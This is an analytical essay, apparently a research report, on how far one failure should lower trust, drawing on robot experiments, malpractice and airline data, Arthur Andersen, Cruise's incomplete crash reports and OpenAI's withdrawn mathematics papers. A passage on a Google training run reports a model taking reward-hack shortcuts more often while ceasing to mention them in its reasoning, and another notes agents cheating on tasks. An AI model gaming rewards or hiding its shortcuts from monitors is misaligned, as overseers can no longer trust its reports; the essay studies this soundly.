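The explanation was true, but players could not see the person being rescued, and a robot that had ignored them for no good reason could have sent the same message. The benefit may also be smaller than it seems, because scores on a longer questionnaire fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and 6.4 without it. These drops are almost the same, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the larger was statistically significant.

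Apologies, denials, promises and explanations work less well after repeated failures. Webb and colleagues describe experiments in which Esterwood and Robert tested all four after a robot had violated people's trust several times. None restored trust to its original level, perhaps partly because the robot kept failing, which left little time for recovery. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite another experiment, in which a robot that failed again after promising to improve lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

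That reaction is sensible, because a new failure is evidence about both the task and the earlier promise. Suppose a developer says it has fixed a fault, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the fix works. The system will fail on 2% of tasks if the fix works and 20% if it doesn't. If the system fails on the next task, the observer's estimate that the fix works should drop to 9%. A second announcement in the same words should therefore carry much less weight than the first.

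### Recovery without an apology

Good performance can restore trust without an apology or explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on the robot or on a coin toss and said how confident they were. The researchers combined each bet and confidence rating into a score from −5 (certain that the coin was the better bet) to +5 (certain that the robot was).

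| What the first video showed | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The robot failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 |
| It froze | −2.46 |
| It put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| It put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| It put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak once the researchers correct for the number of tests they ran. The flask result also has a simple explanation, since 42% of those who watched it thought the robot had succeeded. As in the experiments on blatant mistakes, people did not penalise a failure they had not recognised.

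Everyone then watched two successful attempts. Afterwards, 95% of participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence, and the average score in every group was higher than before the first video. The failure still had a small effect. People whose first video showed only a failure had a final average of 3.88, compared with 4.58 for those whose first video included a success.

This is roughly how a careful observer should respond, at least in direction. Someone who starts with no idea of the robot's success rate should estimate it at 60% after one failure and two successes, and at 80% after three successes. Both estimates favour the robot over the coin. But a robot that dropped every third bottle would also beat a coin, so the bets do not show that people would, or should, trust the robot with breakable objects.

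When the robot failed and then immediately succeeded in the same video, the failure did not measurably lower its score. That makes sense if the robot can easily try again, as it can with a plastic bottle. This would be a poor way to judge an agent that deletes a database, because the first attempt does the damage.

Sometimes another system corrects the error before it causes harm. In Kim, Daneshi and colleagues' *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), 157 people used a simulated service for choosing university courses. In some versions, the human adviser overlooked an invalid choice. Then either an AI assistant caught the error or the adviser found it by checking a rule book. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

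People trusted the adviser less after an error, even when an AI assistant caught it. Without the assistant, average trust was 64 out of 100 when the adviser made an error and 85 when there was none. When the adviser called on the assistant for a check, the averages were 67 and 83. Catching errors did not significantly increase trust in the assistant. Ratings of the adviser and assistant as a team fell on two of three measures, even though the team had produced the right result.

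The lower opinion of the team is defensible. If a checker catches 90% of errors, an adviser who makes errors in 2% of cases passes on errors in 0.2% of cases, and one who makes them in 10% passes them on in 1%. An observer who has just seen an error should expect more errors, including more that get past the checker. The lack of credit for the assistant is harder to justify. People who saw it catch an error had evidence that it worked, whereas a case without errors did not test it. But the assistant was always right and never explained its reasoning, and with only 109 people in the groups that had one, the experiment could have missed a small gain in trust.

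When an AI developer's own checks catch an error before release, the error should lower trust in the work but raise trust in the checks. People who consider only the error give the developer a reason to hide its checks.

### Which repairs are hard to fake

These experiments are an uncertain guide to how the public would judge an AI company. The tasks took two hours at most, the stakes were a few dollars or nothing, and many of the participants were students. Participants judged one person or one robot, while a company's apology may come from a spokesperson who had nothing to do with the failure. Fuoli notes that advice on crisis communication generally recommends apologies for companies, whereas in experiments on individuals, denial worked better after accusations of deliberate wrongdoing. Many of the studies also measured trust by questionnaire, and a total score can rise just because a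 robot seems friendlier.

An observer can judge a developer's response to a failure by how much more likely that response would be if the developer had fixed the problem than if it had not. Suppose half of developers fix the cause of a serious failure. If 95% of those developers apologise and 90% of the others do too, an apology raises the chance that the cause is fixed from 50% to 51%. If 60% of those that fixed it invite an independent tester to try to reproduce the failure, and 6% of the others do, an invitation raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

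| Response | Could a developer that has fixed nothing offer it? | What an observer can check |
|---|---|---|
| General apology | Yes, immediately | Almost nothing |
| Promise to do better | Yes, until the next failure | Whether the failure returns |
| Specific cause | Yes, if it keeps the evidence private | Whether that cause reproduces the failure |
| Tested fix | Only if it can choose an easy test | Results on tests that others choose |
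| Outside access | At the risk of exposure | The outsider's findings |
| Payment for future failures | At a high expected cost | The terms, and whether it pays |

A specific explanation is more informative than an apology only if somebody can check it. A developer can invent an explanation such as "a configuration error exposed the data" as easily as it can say sorry. If it publishes the faulty setting and the relevant logs, other engineers can test whether that setting would have caused the failure and look for the same fault in other products.

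A developer can train a model to handle the exact request that led to the visible mistake but leave closely related requests as dangerous as before. A tester should therefore vary the request and run enough trials to show that the failure rate has fallen, since the model would usually have succeeded on a single trial even before the fix.

A developer may owe victims compensation for past harm, but paying it is little evidence of whether the harm will happen again. A promise to pay for future failures is better evidence. Suppose a system would cause 50 failures a year unrepaired and one a year repaired, and the developer offers to pay $20,000 per failure. The offer would cost $1 million a year without the repair and $20,000 with it. If the offer would bring in $300,000 of business, only a developer that expects the repair to work would expect to gain from making it. But a developer that wrongly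 believes in its repair would make the same offer, so the offer is better evidence that the developer is confident than that the repair works.

Declining to offer these things is also evidence, but weaker. Using the figures for independent testing, a developer that does not invite a tester still has a 30% chance of having fixed the cause. The developer may be declining to protect customers' private data or details that would help an attacker. It could then let a tester work under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results.

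## Statistics from practice: whether one failure predicts the next

Medicine and aviation have kept records for long enough to test whether one failure predicts another years later, which experiments lasting an hour or two cannot do. A doctor with one paid malpractice claim is much more likely than other doctors to have a paid claim later, but an airline's past fatal crashes barely help predict its future ones.

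### Doctors with malpractice claims

*Prevalence and characteristics of physicians prone to malpractice claims* (Studdert, Bismark and Mello, 2016) used the United States' national data bank of malpractice payments to study 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 doctors over ten years. It found that 1% of doctors accounted for 32% of the claims.

That figure makes doctors look more different from one another than they are. The country had very roughly 880,000 doctors, so only about 6% had any paid claim in the decade. If the same number of claims had been spread among doctors at random, the 1% with the most claims would still have had about 17% of the total.

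A better test is to sort doctors by their past malpractice claims and compare their later claims. Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, did this for all 881,876 doctors in the country.

| Paid claims, 2009–2013 | Number of doctors | Share with a paid claim in 2014–2018 | Risk relative to doctors with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 841,961 | 3.3% | 1 |
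| 1 | 34,512 | 12.4% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 4,189 | 22.4% | 6.7 |
| 3 or more | 1,214 | 37.0% | 11.2 |

If claims were only bad luck, the risk would be nearly the same in every row. Instead, it rises much as the estimate of an observer with little data would. If the observer's prior counts as 1/3 of a claim, seeing one claim raises the tally to 4/3, four times the starting value, and seeing a second raises it to 7/3, seven times the starting value. The actual multiples were 3.7 and 6.7.

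Even so, 88% of the doctors with one claim had none in the next five years, and 83% of the doctors with a claim in the second period had none in the first. If medical boards had struck off every doctor with a claim in the first period, they would have removed 39,915 doctors, including 34,251 who had no claim in the following five years. Hyman and colleagues recommend voluntary training after a single claim and stronger measures after two or more. A patient choosing between two otherwise similar doctors can reasonably be less forgiving, because the patient loses little by picking the one with no claims.

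Past claims against a doctor predict further claims, which are not quite the same as further mistakes. Some specialties attract more claims. According to The Hospitalist, neurosurgeons in the data that Studdert and colleagues used had about twice the risk of a repeat claim that internists did. But specialty explains only part of the pattern. In Illinois, where Hyman and colleagues could separate the specialties, doctors with one earlier claim had 3.1 times the risk of those with none in high-risk fields, and 4.2 times the risk in the others. Past claims did not predict new ones more strongly in the 19 states that publish them, which is evidence against the idea that lawyers target doctors who have paid before.

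Differences between doctors in the same specialty are harder to rule out. Some doctors accept sicker patients, which Studdert conceded, though he did not think it explained the whole pattern (Boodman, 2016). Others may give good care but talk to patients badly, and so get sued more often for the same number of errors.

Claims also become less predictive as they age. Among doctors with no claims over a ten-year period, 2.8% had one in the next five years. The rate was 12.2% for doctors whose only claims were in the second half of that period. It was 8.4% for those whose only claims were in the first half, still three times the rate for doctors with no claims.

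### Airlines and fatal crashes

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, has spent decades measuring a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight from a given airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, drew on that work in the 1990s when it considered what to tell the public. The FAA's *Analysis and Interpretation of Safety Data* ranks eight major airlines by this risk over three overlapping decades. A different airline ranked safest in each decade, and each of those three was in the bottom half in the other two.

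The correlation between the airlines' rankings in the two non-overlapping decades, 1974–1983 and 1984–1993, is −0.57, so airlines with a bad first decade tended to have a good second one. With only eight airlines, this could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that a bad record persists. The FAA's *Public Access to Safety Information* concludes that past and future death risk are not statistically correlated among American airlines.

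Nonfatal events were no better a guide to an airline's death risk. Barnett compared airlines' death risk between 1990 and early 1996 with their rates of nonfatal events. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, so airlines with more serious nonfatal accidents had, if anything, a lower death risk. Chance seems a more likely explanation than safer airlines reporting more events. Incidents are easier to leave unreported than serious accidents, so differences in reporting should make the negative correlation stronger for incidents. The FAA also warns against taking the result literally.

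Comparisons between groups of airlines worked better. Airlines from richer countries had consistently lower accident rates than those from poorer countries, and large American jet airlines had lower rates than small regional ones. Some studies also found higher rates among newly founded airlines, though experts disagreed about how to define the groups.

That disagreement mattered after a jet flown by ValuJet, a new low-cost airline, crashed in 1996. According to INFORMS's *HEAD TO HEAD, NO PROOF MAJOR AIRLINES ARE SAFER* (1999), it was the only fatal crash in three million flights by new jet airlines over ten years, a record not significantly different from the established airlines'. The crash still helped put several new airlines out of business. Barnett, who made the comparison, disclosed that a law firm had hired him to defend ValuJet. The comparison is also weak evidence that the new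 airlines were safe, because one crash in three million flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 120 million and one in 540,000.

### Why doctors and airlines differ

One failure multiplies the expected rate m by 1 + v/m², according to the earlier formula, m + v/m, where v is the variance of the possible rates. For doctors, the multiple is close to four. If the true crash rates of the major airlines typically lie within about 20% of their average, v/m² is 0.04, and a crash should raise the estimate for that airline by only 4%.

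The major airlines can be expected to be similar because they fly much the same aircraft and answer to the same regulator. The FAA also points out that a crash investigation often leads to changes that make a similar crash less likely, and those changes usually apply to every airline. Doctors have more freedom to work their own way, and a claim against one seldom changes how the others practise.

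Rarity also makes it hard to find out how much the parties differ. Suppose one airline has a fatal crash every ten million flights on average, another has one every five million, and each makes five million flights in a decade. The chance of exactly one crash in a decade is 30% for the safer airline and 37% for the more dangerous one. If an observer thought an airline was equally likely to be either of the two, and then saw it crash exactly once in a decade, they would be only 55% sure it was the more dangerous one. A standard statistical test would need several centuries of such flights to tell the two apart reliably.

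Crashes have become even rarer. Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*, notes that air accidents killed eight of the more than four billion passengers on scheduled flights in 2017. He warns that yearly totals vary widely when disasters are so rare.

Malpractice claims are also rare for any one doctor, but there are nearly 900,000 doctors, so national data clearly show a pattern that no hospital could see in its own staff. With only eight major airlines to compare, the FAA could not tell whether they were about equally safe or differed by an amount that crash records could not reveal. The ranking is useless to a passenger either way, but the distinction should matter a great deal to a regulator, because an airline could be twice as dangerous as its rivals without a detectable difference in its crash record. The FAA therefore treats inspections as especially important.

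### Arthur Andersen after Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001. On 10 January 2002, Andersen admitted that its employees had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. Clients left, prosecutors charged the firm, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The case is the best-studied example of a single failure destroying an evaluator, and researchers still disagree about how much the failure revealed about the firm.

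Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, looked at the share prices of Andersen's other clients. These companies lost value in the three days after the admission, and those audited by the Houston office, which was responsible for Enron, lost more. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of Andersen's audits. We would expect the Houston result from careful observers, who would worry most about the work of the people closest to the failure.

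However, oil prices also fell sharply at the time. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, argue that this fall and differences in industry between Andersen's clients and its rivals' clients explain the losses. The fall in oil prices could also explain the Houston result, because Houston is the centre of the American oil industry. A study of share prices over three days cannot easily separate the effects of two pieces of bad news that arrive together.

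Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only what investors expected. They might have sold shares because they doubted the accounts, foresaw the cost of changing auditors, or realised that a ruined auditor would not be worth suing.

In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, Eisenberg and Macey (2004) counted how often about 1,000 large public companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After allowing for each client's size, region and industry, they found no evidence that Andersen's clients corrected their accounts more often than those of other large accounting firms. This design comes closest to measuring a failure rate because it includes the audits that went well.

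The comparison has two weaknesses. A company corrects its accounts only if somebody finds the error, so an auditor that hid its mistakes well would have a good record. The comparison could also have missed a moderate difference. For example, if Andersen audited 200 of the companies and 5% of companies normally issue a correction, we would expect ten corrections among its clients. Fifteen would mean a failure rate 50% higher than normal, but chance alone could quite easily produce that many.

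Dyck, Morse and Zingales later found that the new auditors of Andersen's former clients detected more fraud. Andersen may have missed that fraud, but an auditor who takes over a client after a famous scandal also has strong reason to search harder than usual, and would probably find more fraud at any firm's clients.

On this evidence, I think Enron was only a weak sign that Andersen's ordinary audits were worse than its rivals'. The shredding was an integrity failure, and an investor could reasonably react to it much more strongly, because an auditor's whole product is a statement that other people have to take on trust. That concern remains even if Andersen's average audit was as good as anyone else's.

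### Fear of self-driving cars after one death

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that after the crash, 73% of drivers surveyed by AAA, the American motoring organisation, said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in the previous survey. AAA asks this question regularly, and the longer series of results makes it less certain that the crash caused the increase, which is a common explanation.

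| AAA survey | Share afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the crash | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

A larger share of people were afraid in early 2017, a year before the crash, than just after it (Fortune, 2017). The share then fell by 15 points within the year. It also rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, according to figures in Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. Because the share moves this much from one survey to the next, it could have risen by several points in 2018 without the crash.

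The crash probably had some effect, given the timing, but one survey before it and one after cannot isolate that effect, especially as other accidents were in the news. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, which reported the 71% figure, says that AAA attributed the fear to several high-profile accidents. The increase had barely faded by 2019, but fear was well below its earlier level by 2022.

Recent evidence on attitudes toward self-driving vehicles is mixed. AAA's 2025 survey found that 61% of respondents were afraid to ride in one and 26% were unsure. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who would trust one rose from 9% to 13% in a year. But Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, a study for AAA's own research foundation, found that people became less comfortable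 with robotaxis and private self-driving cars over those years. Both results can be right, because fear of riding and comfort are different questions, but quoting only one would be misleading.

*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, October 2026) reports that Americans may be warming to self-driving vehicles but are not ready to give up driving completely. When Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026, only about one in fourteen had ever ridden in a self-driving vehicle. The rest have to judge the technology by what they hear from others, which is often news of accidents.

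American roads see roughly one death for every 85 million miles of driving. Suppose a company's test cars had covered three million miles by 2018. If they were as safe as ordinary traffic, the chance of at least one death by then would be about 3.5%. A death would therefore be good evidence that something was wrong with the company's cars or how it tested them. It would be much weaker evidence about a competitor with different software and stricter rules for the people supervising its cars. AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so we cannot tell from the answers whether people made this distinction.

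### When the count moves the wrong way

All these records include only failures that somebody noticed and wrote down, so the recorded number can rise while the actual number falls, or the reverse.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, compared medication errors across eight hospital units with staff's opinions of how well their unit worked. The units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson argued that their staff were more willing to admit and discuss errors, while nurses in other units kept quiet for fear of punishment.

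Eight units are too few to be conclusive, and higher recorded rates do not prove that the well-led units actually made fewer errors. But a hospital director who punished the units with the most recorded errors might well have punished the best ones.

The reverse happened in a case Google disclosed in October 2026, where a falling count hid a growing problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

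According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, measured by how often hacking-related words appeared in the reasoning. A developer that monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

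Suppose the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, and start with 100 of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of silent shortcuts would have quadrupled. The number the model mentioned at all would have fallen by only about 10%, while hacking-related words fell by 61%. So the model may also have written less about the shortcuts it did mention, which would make them easier to miss.

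In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to disappear, as Hochberg's model of concealment would predict. The run was small and was not part of training any production model, so it does not show how often Google's released models hide shortcuts.

Google found the problem because it had a second measure that did not depend on the model's own account. It also chose to publish the result.

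### Applying the records to AI companies

For common failures, such as an agent cheating on a task, AI developers look more like doctors than like airlines. The cheating rates that Gray Swan measured differ so widely between systems that one failure by an unfamiliar system can justify a large drop in trust. But a developer's products change more from year to year than a doctor does. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so judging either model by the other would have been badly misleading.

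Disasters are closer to the airline case because there are few large developers and, one hopes, few disasters, so nobody will be able to rank developers by such a record. A disaster could still be strong evidence against the developer responsible, even though there would be too few cases to check this statistically. One crash should barely change anyone's opinion of an airline if airlines are about equally safe, after decades of common rules and shared crash investigations. AI developers have no comparable history and may differ much more in safety.

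The airline data also give a reason not to predict major failures from minor ones. A chatbot that often invents references may come from a developer that is careless about everything, or from one that assigns its best people to preventing catastrophes and tolerates small errors. Minor failures would justify expecting major ones only with evidence that links the two, such as a common cause.

None of these fields shows how quickly old evidence about an AI developer loses its value. Claims against doctors were still predictive after five to ten years, but an AI model may be replaced within months. Researchers could measure this by running the same tests on successive releases and checking whether developers with a bad release tend to have another. They cannot measure it from current incident registers, because these rarely record how much people used each release.

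Until someone does this, observers have to choose how much weight to give the old record, and the choice matters most when the new model first fails. Suppose the previous model failed on eight of 1,000 tasks, or 0.8%, and the new model fails on its first task. An observer who thinks the models are practically the same should keep the whole record and raise the estimated failure rate to 0.9%. An observer who gives the old record half its weight, as if it were four failures in 500 tasks, should raise the estimate to 1.0%. If the new model is so different that the old record should get only 1% of its weight, the estimate rises to almost 10%. A developer that advertises a model as completely new should therefore expect the old model's good record to count for little if the new one fails.

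## Case reports: four public failures of AI developers

Few developers have a record complete enough to yield a failure rate, so observers usually have to judge a failure from the facts of the case. Five questions bring out most of what matters:

- How many chances to fail were there?
- Did the failures share a cause?
- Was it a failure of skill or care, or of honesty?
- Who revealed it, and how fast?
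- Had it happened before?

The answers suggest a rough likelihood ratio. In these case reports, an update is small if the ratio is below two, moderate if it is between two and ten, and large if it is above ten. For an observer who starts with a probability of 20%, a ratio of two raises it to 33% and a ratio of ten raises it to 71%. All four cases made headlines, so they are not a fair sample of what goes wrong at AI companies.

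### OpenAI's mathematics release, October 2026

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, as Retraction Watch reported. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one updated citation.

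The withdrawals count as one failure of checking, not three. Papers that build on one another can also fail together later. One manuscript in the release tackles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the manuscript's proof depends on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release.

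After one day, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 papers, or about 0.4%. The collection's error rate could be higher, because hardly anyone had had time to read the papers, some of which run to almost 200 pages, and OpenAI cannot withdraw a paper for an error nobody has found. Suppose readers had thoroughly checked 40 papers by then and found only the original sign error. The error rate among checked papers would be 2.5%, and by the earlier formula for one failure in n tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

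The 722 also include many papers in which a sign error was unlikely to survive. About 45% came with some code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The other 400 or so had no computer check. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language.

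Later checking found many more mistakes, most of them harmless. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a tool in which one AI agent flags possible errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. Liu's team ran it on 11 of OpenAI's manuscripts and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held.

| What was counted | Out of | Share |
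|---|---|---|
| Papers withdrawn after one day | 722 manuscripts | 0.4% |
| Papers withdrawn after one day | about 400 without Lean code | 0.8% |
| Papers withdrawn or revised | 722 manuscripts | 2.4% |
| Papers with any mistake | 11 that OSVerify checked | 100% |
| Papers whose main conclusion failed | 11 that OSVerify checked | 0% |

If the 11 papers were a random sample, an observer could be 95% confident that at least 76% of the papers in the collection contain some mistake, but could not rule out that as many as 24% contain a fatal one. If the team picked papers that looked doubtful or important, neither figure applies to the rest of the collection. The team that reported the tool's success also built it, though the experts' confirmation makes this less of a worry.

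The 11 papers are better evidence of how careful OpenAI was than the withdrawals are. OSVerify ran on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's own models, so the company could have run a similar check before publishing. To judge the company's checks, an observer would also need to know how many false proofs they stopped. The model tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published results on 372. Letting through a handful of false proofs would be a good result if the model had produced thousands of plausible ones, but a poor result if it had produced only ten.

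#### The computer-checked results

Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. The sign error is almost no evidence against these proofs, because Lean would reject a proof that relied on a wrong sign. But the statement proved in Lean could differ from the theorem in the paper.

Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a programmer who states the theorem for natural numbers has written something false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would never accept a proof of it.

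More often, the code proves something true but less than a reader expects. The release includes Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. A reader who assumed it did would be wrong about 13% of the time, much more often than the withdrawals suggest.

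Mathematicians also make mistakes when they translate statements by hand. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a team that translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. However, the translations did not include proofs. A successful proof is some evidence that a statement was translated correctly, because many mistranslated theorems are false and so cannot be proved.

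By mid-November nobody had systematically compared the statements in OpenAI's code with those in its papers, although Xena saw no reason to expect problems. According to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the repository lists the formalisations' review status as "unchecked". Xie looked at 38 of the most prominent problems and found that 19 had Lean code labelled as covering the headline result. Anyone who wants to use one of these results has to look up that particular result, because the average for the collection is a poor guide to it.

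A stronger theorem has since confirmed at least one prominent result. A 199-page manuscript shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians could not previously exclude them. It also covers a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the AI model Claude to prove in Lean the full Riemann hypothesis and its extension to that family, which implies the manuscript's result. Lean's community certified the proof of the hypothesis itself in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both the hypothesis and its extension with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

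#### Earlier failures and other complaints

OpenAI announced the withdrawals itself within 24 hours of the release and attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper. It had also included a warning with the release, so nothing about the error suggests dishonesty.

In its earlier failures in mathematics, OpenAI overstated how new its results were, both in Weil's post about the ten Erdős problems, which Weil later deleted, and in the August announcement of ten advances. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the August paper on packing balls into high-dimensional boxes presented as its own an argument that the mathematician Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI later corrected its claim that the problems had seen no progress for a decade. Two overstatements in ten months are a reason to discount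 the company's claims of novelty, but little reason to expect sign errors.

OpenAI has a better record of judging whether its proofs are correct. In February 2026 it posted attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of lemmas that mathematicians took from their own unpublished research. According to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, it thought at least five were right, and expert reviewers accepted about five. Ten problems is a small sample, but outsiders can see every attempt.

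Many mathematicians objected to the release for reasons unrelated to the error. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that wants to protect mathematics as a human pursuit, called the publication of more than 700 documents at once a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. The article also mentions a September accusation, which OpenAI denies, that the company used two mathematicians' data and ideas in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

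All of these complaints could be justified even if every theorem in the collection were true. They concern courtesy, credit and clarity, and the Navier–Stokes accusation, if proved, would be an integrity failure. Unclear writing does lower the error count, because experts find fewer mistakes in papers they cannot follow. The article's writer also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". That verdict means little unless we know how often ChatGPT calls correct proofs wrong.

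The case is weak evidence against OpenAI's care in checking papers without Lean proofs, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5, mostly because of the 11 papers that OSVerify checked. It is also weak evidence that OpenAI readily corrects mistakes. The model's mathematical ability looks the same as before. Readers who took the release for 722 established theorems should change their minds much more, but they have mainly learned that they misread the announcement.

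### Cruise and the account it gave regulators, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

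#### The collision

The first impact is weak evidence against Cruise's technology, since the car had very little time to react to an accident somebody else had caused. The dragging is much stronger evidence. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human would have realised there had been an impact and stopped to investigate.

Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a human at the wheel. When the company recalled all 950 cars the next month, it estimated that the old software would have caused a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is 39% at the worse end of that range and 5% at the better end. The crash therefore fits the worse end better, although Cruise already knew about the crash when it chose the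 range.

All the cars had the same flaw, so the crash was evidence about the whole fleet, and one software update could fix them all. Cruise had already recalled its software after a crash in 2022 and again after one of its cars ran into the back of a bus in March 2023. In August 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had asked it to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. These were different mistakes, but together with the dragging they were reason to trust Cruise's cars moderately less in unusual situations.

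#### The incomplete account

The day after the crash, Cruise staff met with several government agencies. They planned to play a video that included the dragging, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody told the officials what they might have missed. The company also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and out of its statement to journalists.

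Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The public learned of it on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits.

People disputed for a year whether this was incompetence or dishonesty. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

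An observer should not treat the incomplete accounts Cruise gave to different agencies as separate deceptions, because the meetings took place within about a day and followed the same plan. The written reports are stronger evidence. Cruise filed another report to NHTSA ten days after the crash, when the confusion of the first morning was no longer an excuse, and again omitted the dragging.

Few honest companies would do this twice about the most serious fact of a crash, so the case supports much less trust in Cruise's honesty with regulators. With a likelihood ratio of ten, an observer who had thought there was a 10% chance that Cruise was dishonest with regulators should have raised it to 53%, and the later admission justifies going higher. The case also supports less trust in Cruise's earlier safety figures, because much of the evidence for them came from Cruise.

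#### The penalties and the end of the business

| Authority | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Fined Cruise $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Fined it $1.5 million and required extra safety reports |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | Fined it $500,000 and deferred prosecution for three years |

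The fines total about $2.1 million, which is trivial for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. If regulators could have imposed only fines of this size, hiding the dragging might well have been profitable.

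In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The closure therefore does not show how much anyone had learned about Cruise's safety. Cruise might have survived the scandal with more patient owners, or run out of money even if it had given an honest account of the crash.

### OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

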